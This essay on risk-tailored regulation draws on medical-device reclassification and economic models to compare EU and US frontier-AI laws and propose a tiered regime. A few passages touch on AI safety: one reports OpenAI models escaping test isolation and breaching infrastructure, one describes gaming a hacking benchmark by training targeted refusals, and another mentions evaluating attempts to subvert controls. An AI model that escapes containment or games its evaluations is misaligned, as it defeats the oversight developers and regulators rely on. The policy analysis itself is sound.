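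These thresholds are calculations of what would be best, and no agency has tried them to see whether patients do better. The FDA has moved cautiously in this direction. It published guidance on Bayesian methods, which combine a trial's results with earlier evidence, for medical devices in 2010 but only recently for drugs, according to Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026). The first approach in its draft guidance still adjusts trials to match the usual kind of error rate (*fda guidance on bayesian clinical trials*, 2026). So an agency can become more flexible about evidence while keeping much the same standard for every disease.

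### Moving devices to a lighter class

For decades, the FDA has set different requirements for medical devices depending on their risk class. In a survey of 204 mostly young companies, meeting those requirements cost a firm an average of $75 million in Class III, the highest-risk class, and $24 million in Class II. Class I devices generally need no approval.

Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied what happened when the FDA moved whole types of device to a less strictly regulated class. The main comparisons cover 12 types that went from Class III to Class II and 56 that went from Class II to Class I. Rogers compared each with similar types that stayed in their class, and found no sign that the reclassified types and their comparisons had been developing differently before the change.

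After device types moved from Class III to Class II, patents and new products rose by 140% or more. The number of first-time entrants rose by 600%, though from a base of only one company per device type every ten years. Submissions rose by about 850% among the least experienced companies and about 50% among the most experienced. Heavy regulation had apparently protected companies that already knew how to deal with the FDA.

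The effect of these moves on safety is less clear. Serious incidents did not rise by a statistically significant amount, but Rogers's preferred comparison suggests a sizeable increase in hospitalisations. Fiedler's *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"* described the safety results in an earlier version of the paper as mixed and somewhat noisy.

More surprisingly, when devices moved from Class II to Class I, hospitalisations linked to them fell by 61% to 71%, compared with what Rogers would otherwise have expected. Prices for procedures that used the devices fell by 32%, but this figure comes from only 15 types, and a different way of matching devices to procedures gives a fall of about 13%.

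Rogers attributes the safety gains mainly to lawsuits. In the 1990s, companies could often defend themselves in court by showing that the FDA had cleared a device. They lost this defence when the device moved to Class I, so they had more reason to prevent injuries. Two findings support this explanation. Safety improved more at large companies, which cannot escape damages as easily by going bankrupt. Safety did not change when the FDA deregulated another group of devices in 2015, by which time the defence was no longer available.

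The age of the technology mattered too. Rogers estimates that moving a type of device from Class III to Class II no longer makes it less safe once the type is about 30 years old. For moves from Class II to Class I, the estimate is about 63 years. The exact ages are uncertain, and with another measure of safety, age's influence on the effect of moves to Class I was too weak to distinguish from chance. But the general pattern makes sense, because engineers and regulators have had time to learn how an old type of device fails.

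The FDA also chose the devices in a way that companies could not easily game. For many of the moves to Class I, it looked at past injury reports for the whole type of device and applied an undisclosed cut-off. The results therefore apply to fairly safe, established devices and are weak evidence of what would happen if a regulator put new or dangerous ones in a lighter class.

Companies could also petition the FDA for a lighter class. Rogers excluded these cases from the main comparisons, and found that patents rose more than twice as much in the long run after a petition as after the FDA's own decisions. Companies evidently ask for lighter rules where they expect to gain most. Petitions are therefore useful for finding rules that hold back new products, but they don't show whether lighter rules would be safe.

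### What separates success from failure

Three conditions help explain why some of these rules worked better than others:

| Rule | Can the firm change the feature without reducing the harm? | Does the harm become visible soon? | Can the regulator undo a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel targets by weight | Yes, by making cars heavier | Fuel use does; crash deaths take years | Only for future cars |
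| Capital by banks' own risk estimates | Yes, by reporting less risk | Only when borrowers default | Not for loans already made |
| Bank rules by size | Not easily | Not to depositors, until the run | Not after a run starts |
| Longer trials for stents | Not easily | Partly, during the trial | Only for stents not yet implanted |
| Device classes by injury record | Not easily | Yes, for established types | Yes, for devices still on sale |
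| Drug standards by disease | Not easily | It varies | Only for future prescriptions |

The strongest evidence concerns whether a firm controls the feature that determines how it is regulated. Japanese manufacturers and German banks both changed the number their rules depended on, while the harm stayed the same or grew. This control is a problem only if firms can change the number without reducing the harm. The rule works as intended if a manufacturer makes a device safer to qualify for a less strictly regulated class.

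The feature used to classify products must also track the risk, even if firms cannot easily manipulate it, as the failure of Silicon Valley Bank shows. Officials can check this only if harm becomes visible in time for them to correct the class. Rogers's results for older devices and the finding that better monitoring of stents could allow lighter testing both support this condition.

None of the studies directly tests whether a regulator's ability to undo a mistake matters. It still belongs among the conditions because a regulator that creates a lighter class is relying partly on incomplete evidence, and a mistake does much less harm if the regulator can reverse it. Six cases are also too few to show how the conditions interact, particularly since the evidence on drugs comes from a calculation and each case uses a different measure of success.

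### Applying the three conditions to AI models

Developers can easily change some of the features that might determine a model's class. Suppose a law requires 30 days of outside testing for any model that scores 50 or more on a hacking test, and none for the rest. The developer in the earlier example, which earns $20 million a month, would gain about that much by lowering its model's score from 52 to 49. It might do so by training the model to refuse questions like those in the test while leaving most of its hacking ability intact. Models would then cluster on the favourable side of the threshold, as the Japanese cars did.

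A gradual rule would reduce the temptation. If the testing period rose by one day for each point above 22, the same change in score would save only three days, or about $2 million. Keeping the test questions secret would also help, much as the FDA's undisclosed cut-off did, but developers would then find it harder to predict how a regulator would treat their models.

A developer's own assessment of risk has the same weakness as a German bank's, because the developer gains from a low estimate and outsiders have trouble checking it. Safeguards are a little better as a basis for classifying a model, since an evaluator can test them, but a developer could loosen them after its model has qualified for lighter rules. A product's name is a worse basis, because products with different names, such as Fable and Mythos, can share an underlying model.

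Whether anyone can download a model is a much better feature to base a rule on. The developer controls it, but changing it also changes the risk, because a developer that keeps its model on its own servers can still withdraw it. The rule is also cheap to enforce, because a published model, like a shop open on a Sunday, is visible to everyone.

Some harms become visible sooner than others. Users notice wrong answers and billing errors quickly, and the developer of a hosted model can check its records for misuse. Nobody has such records for a model that people run on their own computers. Even the developer of a hosted model can miss a serious weakness for a long time, as Anthropic did with the eleven-month gap in its filters. For a catastrophe that has never happened, there is no record of injuries to compare with a cut-off.

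The FDA can wait decades for evidence about a type of medical device, but developers replace frontier AI models within months, so a regulator would have to judge each new model partly by the record of earlier ones. That is reasonable for common mistakes that earlier models also made, but much less so for an ability that none of them had.

A regulator that misjudges a hosted model can order its withdrawal, but it cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The experience with devices therefore supports lighter rules mainly for the ordinary harms of hosted models, and only if a model's class depends on something developers cannot easily fake. None of the six cases supports a lighter class for a downloadable model with dangerous new abilities, where harm may stay hidden and the regulator cannot reverse its decision.

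Legal liability would matter even for hosted models. Devices became safer in Class I when their makers lost a defence against lawsuits and had enough money to pay damages. A law that gave AI developers both lighter testing requirements and protection from lawsuits would remove the pressure that, on Rogers's evidence, made lighter rules safe.

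## What existing AI laws vary, and what they treat as the product

When the FDA moves a type of device to a lighter class, everyone knows which objects it means. A legislature that writes an AI rule must first choose what the rule is about. It can pick any of four things:

- the model, meaning the trained weights, whatever anyone later builds around them
- the system sold, meaning a model together with its safeguards and the conditions for getting access to it
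- the use, such as screening job applicants or summarising a doctor's notes
- the developer, meaning the company that trains the model.

Social value and expected harm differ between them, so good estimates for the wrong one can still lead to a bad decision.

### Three hard cases

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026. Like Fable 5 and Mythos 5, they share one underlying model, according to the company's announcement. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos is for cybersecurity and biomedical research organisations that apply for it.

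Suppose that releasing such a model to everyone without safeguards would create $60 million of value and $90 million of expected harm a month. Adding safeguards to the public version lowers the value to $50 million and the expected harm to $10 million. The restricted version adds $15 million of value and $3 million of expected harm. A regulator that judged each system sold would allow both versions, but one that judged the model without safeguards would ban it, and society would lose a net gain of $52 million a month.

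But some of the harm comes from the model itself. Suppose the risk of thieves stealing the weights adds another $4 million a month in expected harm. Withdrawing the public version wouldn't reduce that risk, because the developer would still have the weights. If the regulator assessed the two systems separately, it might count the $4 million twice or miss it.

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data, creates a different problem because it can make the original developer's safety tests out of date. Suppose a small company downloads an open model and spends $5,000 on fine-tuning that also removes the model's refusals of dangerous requests. The company can't afford to repeat the tests, and it couldn't pay for the damage if the model caused a disaster.

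A developer may also use a model only internally, for example to write code or do AI research. That model has no customers, so its consumer surplus is zero and its surplus gap equals its whole social value. A consumer-minded regulator would want to stop it if it posed any expected harm, but a rule about sales wouldn't apply to it.

| What the rule is about | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | A fine-tuned open model | A model used only inside its developer |
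|---|---|---|---|
| Model | One product | The law must define when a changed copy is a new model | Covered, if duties start before release |
| System sold | Two products | Covered if somebody sells it, but not if people just download it | Not covered |
| Use | Many products | Covers businesses, but rarely attackers | Covered only if the law counts internal work as a use |
| Developer | One company with one set of duties | The company that fine-tunes it is often too small to be covered | Covered |

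### Arguments for each choice

The main argument for regulating uses is that the same model can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) points out that concerns about chatbots in medical screening might not apply to similar technology in a grammar checker. The company that builds the medical tool also knows more about patients than the model's developer.

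However, criminals don't tell a regulator how they plan to use a model. Fixing a common flaw separately for each use can also be wasteful. If a thousand companies each spend $50,000 working around the same flaw, they spend $50 million in total on something the developer might have fixed for $2 million.

Regulating models deals with such flaws once, and a regulator can do it before anyone has built a product. This approach suits abilities that are dangerous in almost any setting, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon. But testing the model alone leaves out the safeguards and access limits that distinguish Fable from Mythos.

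*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argues for regulating developers. The rules would apply to a company based on features such as how much it spends on AI research, rather than whether one of its models crosses a technical threshold. They would cover internal models, security against theft and how the company makes decisions, and wouldn't need rewriting each time it releases a new version. But they would treat a company's safest and most dangerous models the same, and may not apply at all to a small company with one very dangerous model.

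### How a weak rule can make products less safe

Regulating one company also changes what other companies do. In Laufer and colleagues' economic model, a developer builds some safety into a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist company adds more while adapting it for its customers. Safer products earn more revenue, which the two companies share.

In the simplest version, β₀ is the safety of the developer's model, β₁ is the safety of the finished product and δ is the developer's share of the revenue. With the other constants set to 1, the two companies earn:

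Developer: δβ₁ − β₀²

Specialist: (1 − δ)β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)²

The squared terms are the costs of safety work, which rise faster as a company does more of it. If the companies split revenue equally without regulation, each adds 0.25 to the product's safety, for a total of 0.5.

Suppose a regulator requires the specialist's product to have a safety level of at least 0.38, which the product already exceeds. The developer can now stop its own safety work and leave the specialist to meet the requirement alone. The developer then earns 0.19, slightly more than the 0.1875 it earned before, and the product's safety falls by 24%.

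Without the rule, this wouldn't have been worthwhile, because a specialist that started from an unsafe model would have stopped at 0.25 and the developer would have earned only 0.125.

| Minimum safety required | Developer's model (β₀) | Finished product (β₁) | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.38 for the finished product | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
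| 0.49 for the finished product | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 for the finished product | 0.29 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the model and 1 for the finished product | 0.50 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Laufer and colleagues use 0.49 as their example. They prove that however the companies divide the revenue, some weak requirement backfires in this way, as long as each company gets a share. The effect is larger when the developer gets more of the revenue. A later version of *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* extends the warning from rules that fall only on specialists to rules that fall mostly on them.

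A strict requirement on the specialist alone makes the product safer, but the developer takes all the gains and the specialist only breaks even. Adding a requirement for the developer gives the same safety and leaves both companies better off than with no rules. Without rules, each company does too little safety work because it pays the full cost of that work but receives only half of the extra revenue. They could promise each other to do more, but the specialist acts last and would gain by breaking its promise if the two requirements did not bind both companies.

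A rule is "weak" here if it demands no more safety than companies would have provided anyway. A legislature can't directly observe how much safety that is, and the amount may rise as developers improve their safeguards, so a requirement that was strict when it passed could become weak later.

The model treats safety as a single quantity, so a specialist can make up for anything the developer leaves undone. That is plausible for many errors in medical notes, but much less so for knowledge of weapons, which a specialist may be unable to remove from an AI system. In that case the developer couldn't leave the work to the specialist, but a rule for specialists wouldn't reduce the danger either. Laufer cautions in Fast Company Middle East that the model does not measure the effect of any existing law.

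### The laws as of December 2026

The EU's AI Act has rules for both uses and models. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and sets strict requirements for high-risk ones, such as hiring. For chatbots and some other systems, the main requirement is to disclose that they are AI. The Act also has a separate class for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model belongs in it if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission can add models below that threshold, and a developer can argue that its model doesn't belong.

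Three US states have passed laws specifically for frontier developers. California's took effect on January 1, 2026, and requires risk assessments, safety disclosures and incident reports, according to Center Forward (2026). New York amended its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in March 2026 to match California's law more closely. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, find minor but meaningful differences between the two laws but consider their convergence more important. Illinois enacted its law on July 6, 2026, and is the first state to require annual audits by an independent third party, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

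There is no equivalent federal law. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Its frontier provisions closely track the three state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In July they introduced one part of the draft as H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill's referral to two House committees on July 23 as the latest action. It will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

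| | EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | H.R. 9925 (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Commission can enforce since August 2, 2026 | In force | Starts January 1, 2027 | Signed; safety frameworks and audits start in 2028 | In committee |
| What it covers | Models | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models | Developers and models; emergency orders can also target systems |
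| Threshold | 10²⁵ operations, or a Commission decision | 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Same as California | Same as California | 10²⁶ operations; more duties at higher revenue and AI spending |
| Main duties | Evaluate models, reduce risks, report incidents | Publish a safety framework and model reports, report incidents | Similar to California, plus registration | Similar to New York, plus a yearly outside audit | Similar to Illinois, plus licensed verifiers for the largest developers |
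| Maximum penalty | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | $1 million a day; $10 million a day for defying an emergency order |
| Power to stop a release | Yes | No | No | No | Yes, for imminent catastrophic risk |
| Money for oversight | Commission budget | State budget | Fees from large developers | Fees from large developers | Developers pay auditors and registration fees |

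These laws handle the hard cases differently. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that fine-tunes a model generally takes on a model provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. The company that spent $5,000 would be far below that. New York's definition of a frontier developer also excludes it, because a developer must have used the required amount of compute itself.

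The US texts go further on internal models than the AI Act, which mainly covers models on the European market. New York and Illinois require large developers to submit summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use to the state, normally every three months. H.R. 9925 contains a similar duty, and its emergency orders could restrict internal use or even development.

### Tailoring by the developers themselves

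Apart from their thresholds, the state laws contain almost no product-specific rules. They require each large developer to publish a safety framework that describes which dangerous capabilities the developer looks for and what it does when it finds them. New York also lets the developer define in its framework when a changed model differs enough to need a new public report. So a model's treatment can depend on its measured risk, in a way the developer chooses.

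New York can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, which gives developers a reason to promise little. Suppose one company promises to delay any model that scores above 50 on a hacking test, and another promises only to consider suitable precautions. If both release a model that scores 60 without delaying it, only the first has clearly broken its framework.

The audit in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* examines compliance rather than whether the framework is good enough, so it would catch the first company but might pass the second. H.R. 9925 is meant to close this gap. A federal official would set minimum requirements for frameworks, and the largest developers would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether their precautions are adequate.

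Representative Scott Franklin, who supports the bill, says it avoids "one-size-fits-all mandates" by tying coverage to AI research spending, according to Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Tying coverage to spending varies the rules between companies, but a company in the top class has the same basic duties for every frontier model it makes. Its verifier can, however, report more often when the risks are greater.

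### How well compute and revenue stand in for harm

Training compute is a convenient threshold because developers can estimate it before training begins and officials can check it against data-centre records. More compute also usually makes a model more capable. But capability tends to raise both social value and potential harm, so compute doesn't show which is larger. It also doesn't reflect safeguards, so Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 get the same figure.

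Compute becomes a worse guide to a model's capabilities as training methods improve. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the concern that thresholds can miss smaller models that gained worrying capabilities through more efficient training. Suppose the compute needed for a particular ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train this year is above the US threshold. Next year, an equally capable model would take about 6.7 × 10²⁵, which is below the US threshold but above the EU's.

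H.R. 9925 would let officials raise its compute threshold to exempt models that turned out to be safe, but never lower it to cover smaller models that turned out to be dangerous. The bill has this restriction even though it directs officials to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency.

Revenue is a poorer guide to harm. It mostly indicates whether a company can afford to comply. It is also related to whether the company could pay for damage, but that is a reason to put stricter duties on developers with less revenue, because liability works worst for those that can't pay. A revenue threshold exempts many of them from the stricter duties.

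Different thresholds also cover different companies. H.R. 9925 sets its threshold for large developers at $1 billion in AI spending and $50 million in revenue over three years. A company that spent $3 billion on AI and earned $100 million in total over three years would be a large developer under H.R. 9925 but not under New York's law. The reverse is true of a company that earns $600 million a year, mostly from other products, and has spent $200 million on AI, including training one frontier model.

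This matters because the bill would override state laws on the same subjects. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets. The second company would then no longer have to publish a framework or pay for an audit. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written because it overrides so much state law.

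A company that spends billions on internal models but has no revenue would not count as large under any of the US texts. It would still have to report serious incidents, and H.R. 9925 would allow emergency orders against it.

Compute and revenue work better for deciding who must file a report than for deciding who may release a model. Suppose a report costs $1 million. If 1% of the models near the threshold have a flaw that would do $500 million of damage, and a report leads someone to fix it half the time, each report prevents $2.5 million of damage on average. Requiring reports on all of these models is then worthwhile even though most are harmless, but the same reasoning would not justify banning them all.

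### What counts as harm

The US texts cover only very large accidents and attacks, which are the worst part of the distribution of h. They define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A model that caused twenty separate incidents of $900 million each would do $18 billion of damage without meeting the definition.

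The laws also limit which kinds of harm they cover. New York and Illinois list expert help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but include cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. California uses the same definition as New York, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A cyberattack in which a criminal directs a model step by step therefore seems to fall outside all three laws, although officials worried about hostile users of this kind when they restricted Fable in June. H.R. 9925 adds help with cyber weapons to the harms it covers.

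### Benefits, bans and budgets

None of the three state laws makes a developer's duties depend on a model's social value. H.R. 9925 comes closest to the planner's rule. It treats precautions as acceptable if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", given the probability and size of both. This amounts to comparing S with the catastrophic part of E[h]. But the bill doesn't specify whether the benefits include the developer's profit, which is the point on which a consumer-minded regulator and a planner would disagree.

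The licensed verifiers would apply that test, but the Secretary of Commerce would use a different one for emergency orders. The Secretary could suspend or restrict any frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, regardless of the model's benefits. The bill defines such a risk as "present or impending", so the disaster need not be close. Suppose a model is worth $40 billion a year and has a 0.5% chance each year of causing a $2 billion incident. Its expected harm is $10 million a year, or one four-thousandth of its value. The Secretary could still suspend it if a 0.5% chance counts as material.

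This is a power to impose precautionary bans. A first order can last up to 45 days, and courts can hear only constitutional challenges to it until the Secretary issues a final order. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary needs a new finding to renew it. In the terms of Figueroa and colleagues, ϕ is close to 1 at first and may then fall. Their proposal would make ϕ depend on V, S or the gap between them, but here it depends on none of these.

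The Secretary could limit an order to certain users, certain forms of access, or versions that lack particular safeguards. The government could therefore restrict Mythos and leave Fable on sale, whereas its June directive covered both.

An order would also cover fine-tuned copies and later models trained largely on the original's outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. Someone who had already downloaded an open model could probably keep using it.

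The states have no comparable power. In the EU, by contrast, the Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model.

Fines differ almost as much. New York's maximum fine for a repeat violation is $3 million, or 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company it counts as large. Under the AI Act, a company with annual revenue of $10 billion could owe $300 million. New York's fines depend on the severity of the violation, such as a missing report, whereas fines in the economic model depend on the harm a product does.

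Budgets matter most where a regulator has strong powers. New York and Illinois charge large developers for the cost of running their laws, so their agencies depend less on yearly funding from legislators. The fees in H.R. 9925 cover only registration, so the Commerce Department would need other funding to investigate models before issuing emergency orders. The bill also lets it issue a first order without a technical assessment. If officials expect courts to overturn some of their final orders, a small budget could encourage them to order a ban first and investigate later, as it did for product B.

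## What a tailored regime for AI models would contain

No existing law sets a regulator's powers over a model by comparing the model's harm with its value, but a legislature could write one using parts that research or experience already supports. The law would give all frontier developers the same minimum duties, sort models into a few classes, and give the regulator different powers over each class.

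### A common minimum

Every frontier developer would have to protect its models from theft, report serious incidents, explain in writing why each model is safe enough, and let outside evaluators examine its models. The regulator needs this information to choose a model's class, so these duties can't depend on the class.

The duties must also begin before release. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that during internal cybersecurity tests, the company's models got past the controls meant to isolate them. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests on a finished model shortly before release could not have caught this.

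The reporting duty should explicitly cover such incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds key limitations in the EU's version and urges a reading based on the law's purpose so that similar incidents are reported.

The minimum requirements should not include expensive duties. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. Suppose a cheap model has monthly running costs of $10 million, profit of $1 million and expected harm of $0.3 million. The same overhead would add $2 million to its monthly costs and drive it off the market, to prevent at most $0.3 million in harm.

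### Three classes

A model's class would depend on the ratio of its expected harm to its social value. Social value means what society would lose if only that model disappeared, and expected harm means the harm expected from the model beyond what its replacements would cause.

| | Standard | Contested | Restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | Below a tenth of social value | From a tenth of social value up to all of it | Above social value |
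| Release | Immediate | To a limited group, then to everyone | To vetted users, if that release qualifies for a lower class |
| Power to stop a release without proof | None | One pause of up to 60 days | Full |
| Fines for proven harm | Up to the full profit | Up to the full profit | Below the full profit |
| Investigation budget | Spot checks | Largest near the upper boundary | Large near the boundary, smaller far above it |
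| If the regulator misses its deadline | The model stays on sale | Wider release goes ahead | The restriction continues |
| Class expires after | 12 months | 6 months | 6 months |

The upper boundary is the planner's rule for a product whose harm is unknown. The lower boundary allows for error, since a standard model is still worth more than the harm it does even if that harm is ten times the estimate.

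The powers mostly follow the limits that Figueroa and colleagues derive for a consumer-minded regulator. The 60-day pause is compatible with their rule against bans without proof when the harm is moderate, because sales in their model stop during every investigation. This regime leaves out their boundary at consumer surplus because the surplus gap is usually small compared with a tenfold error in the harm estimate.

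The gap still matters for fines, because a regulator focused on consumers would ban some models worth keeping unless it could make their developers compensate users for their losses.

Officials can't directly measure the ratio of harm to value when the harm is a rare catastrophe. They would have to publish proxies for it, such as a model's scores on tests of dangerous abilities and its number of close substitutes. Publishing a model's weights would count as a separate release with its own regulatory class.

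### Rewards for disclosure and dates for review

The regulator can't ban models in the standard and contested classes without proof of harm, so the threat of a ban gives their developers no reason to look for it. The regime would therefore charge developers a fee for the regulator's testing unless they had already established the facts themselves. It would also reduce the fine for a developer that reports a flaw before anyone else finds it.

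The reduction in the fine for disclosing a flaw has to be large. Suppose a developer discovers a flaw that costs $4 million to fix, the fine is $50 million, and the regulator has a 30% chance of finding the flaw itself. Hiding it costs the developer 0.3 × ($50 million + $4 million) = $16.2 million on average, so it will disclose only if the reduced fine is below $12.2 million. If the developer would also owe $10 million in compensation claims whether it discloses the flaw or the regulator finds it, the reduced fine must be below $5.2 million.

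Cancelling the compensation would make disclosure cheaper, but it would also remove the liability that seems to have made lighter device rules safe. Doubling the fine for hiding a flaw is a better option, because the developer would then disclose as long as the reduced fine for doing so was below $20.2 million.

Classes would expire because models, their uses and their substitutes change, and a firm can quickly outgrow its rules, as Silicon Valley Bank did. A serious incident or a major new ability would trigger an earlier review. The regulator could move a model to a stricter or looser class, but only on evidence it has examined. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a developer's growing confidence is a poor reason to relax a limit.

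*Radical Optionality* argues that governments can prepare to regulate before they know which risks will materialise, by building strong institutions with flexible authority and access to information. It criticises the precautionary principle for giving little guidance about what to regulate.

### Safety cases

The written explanation in the common minimum could be a safety case, which is a developer's structured argument that a model is safe enough for a particular release. For example, a developer might claim that a public release won't help untrained people build a biological weapon. It would support this with narrower claims, such as that the model lacks certain knowledge or that filters block the relevant requests, and give evidence for each.

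Safety cases suit a tailored regime because the argument that a model is safe depends on the model and how it is released. The strength of that argument depends on how its claims fit together. If it needs four independent claims to be true and each has a 95% chance of being true, the whole argument has an 81% chance of holding. If either of two independent safeguards is enough and each has a 10% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1%. But safeguards often share weaknesses, and multiplying their failure rates then makes a model look much safer than it is.

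In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a late stage of training. The company treats full safety cases as an aspiration. It acknowledges that they are difficult to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unprecedented complexity.

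The developer also writes its own case, much as German banks supplied their own risk estimates. According to Constantin, OpenAI began rewriting its safety framework after its Astra model neared a critical threshold for cybersecurity. The new framework may be better, but a regulator shouldn't let a developer change a legal threshold as its model approaches it.

### Approval before release

The restricted class works like an approval scheme, since a developer must produce evidence before it can sell to the public. The most detailed plan for applying this to AI is Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), which adapts the process that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses for new types of aircraft. It would cover every model above a large compute threshold, in four steps:

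1. Before training, the developer applies for authorization. It gives a timeline, estimates how the model's abilities will progress, and shows that it has suitable safety and security measures.
2. During training, the regulator lists the requirements for release, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
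4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a "deployment card" with the conditions for its use and the safety measures that must continue.

The regulator writes a separate list of requirements for each model, so only the threshold is the same for every model. The scheme also applies early enough to cover accidents during training and theft of the weights.

The plan names five difficulties. Developers might use a model without permission, for example internally. Regulators might be unable to list everything that makes a model safe, or to find reliable experiments for each item. The compute threshold might cover safe models, and the process might slow American innovation. The two difficulties for regulators are the most serious, and OpenAI's doubts about safety cases suggest that both remain.

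A restricted model stays restricted if the regulator misses its deadline. If approval were automatic after the deadline, an overworked agency would approve whatever it hadn't had time to study. *Certified Safe* recounts that the 1938 law on drug safety gave the FDA only 60 days to deny an unsafe drug, and that Congress raised this to 180 days in 1962.

The regulator should do some of the investigating even in the restricted class, because developers who bear the whole burden of proof do too much research into harm. Figueroa and colleagues show that this happens when a developer can earn nothing without its own evidence. Under the assumptions used earlier for product B, the developer would spend 58% of its resources on that research, when the efficient share is a sixth, and the product's chance of working would fall to 67%.

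Lawmakers have since adopted parts of this approach, but neither the EU's law nor the proposed US bill requires approval for every frontier release.

### Principles that harden into rules

A regulator that can't yet list every requirement could begin with broad principles. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes principles, such as keeping frontier systems safe and secure, from rules, such as a requirement to run a particular test. Rules are easier to enforce and more predictable, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. The paper recommends starting mostly with principles, overseeing developers closely, and building up the regulator's capacity. Over time, the approach should probably become more rule-based.

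Their advice rests on seven assumptions:

- The risks are poorly understood and change quickly.
- Many safety practices are still new.
- Developers are best placed to improve those practices.
- Developers' incentives don't match the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- Regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.
- Developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

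Most of these still look right in late 2026, but the assumption that regulators can judge a company's practices is doubtful. Even METR's specialists had trouble judging Anthropic's methods, and a regulator with less expertise would struggle more.

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) proposes a flexible regulator of this kind for the UK, which would cover only the most advanced AI development.

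The common minimum can consist of rules from the start, because officials can easily check compliance with requirements such as incident reporting. Principles fit the contested and restricted classes, where each case is still unusual. Once the regulator has decided several similar cases in the same way, it can turn its practice into a rule. Until then, it should publish the reasons for its decisions, because otherwise outsiders can't tell whether it is applying a principle or exercising unlimited discretion.

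### Private verifiers

Governments could also leave much of the checking to private companies. In a "regulatory market", developers must buy compliance services from them. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to 2023 proposals by Hadfield and Clark and by Bova and colleagues. The licensed verifiers in the proposed US bill would be a version of it. Private verifiers can pay more than a public agency and specialise in one kind of risk.

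If developers choose their own verifiers, the main danger is that they will choose lenient ones. Suppose a verifier earns $5 million a year from a developer and has a 50% chance of losing the contract if it reports a serious flaw. Reporting the flaw then costs it $2.5 million on average, while hiding it costs only $1 million on average if there is a 5% chance of a $20 million penalty. The penalty would have to exceed $50 million to make reporting the better choice financially, and a penalty that large might bankrupt a small firm. It would be simpler for the regulator to assign verifiers, so that a harsh report doesn't cost them business.

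### Evaluators inside the companies

Since October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have let some outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. It specifies that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

The Ukrainian article *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look Under the Hood* (Sizov, 2026) reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that bank regulators station in the largest banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories such as customer data and model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

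OpenAI's programme is more limited. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six of its staff to spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests.

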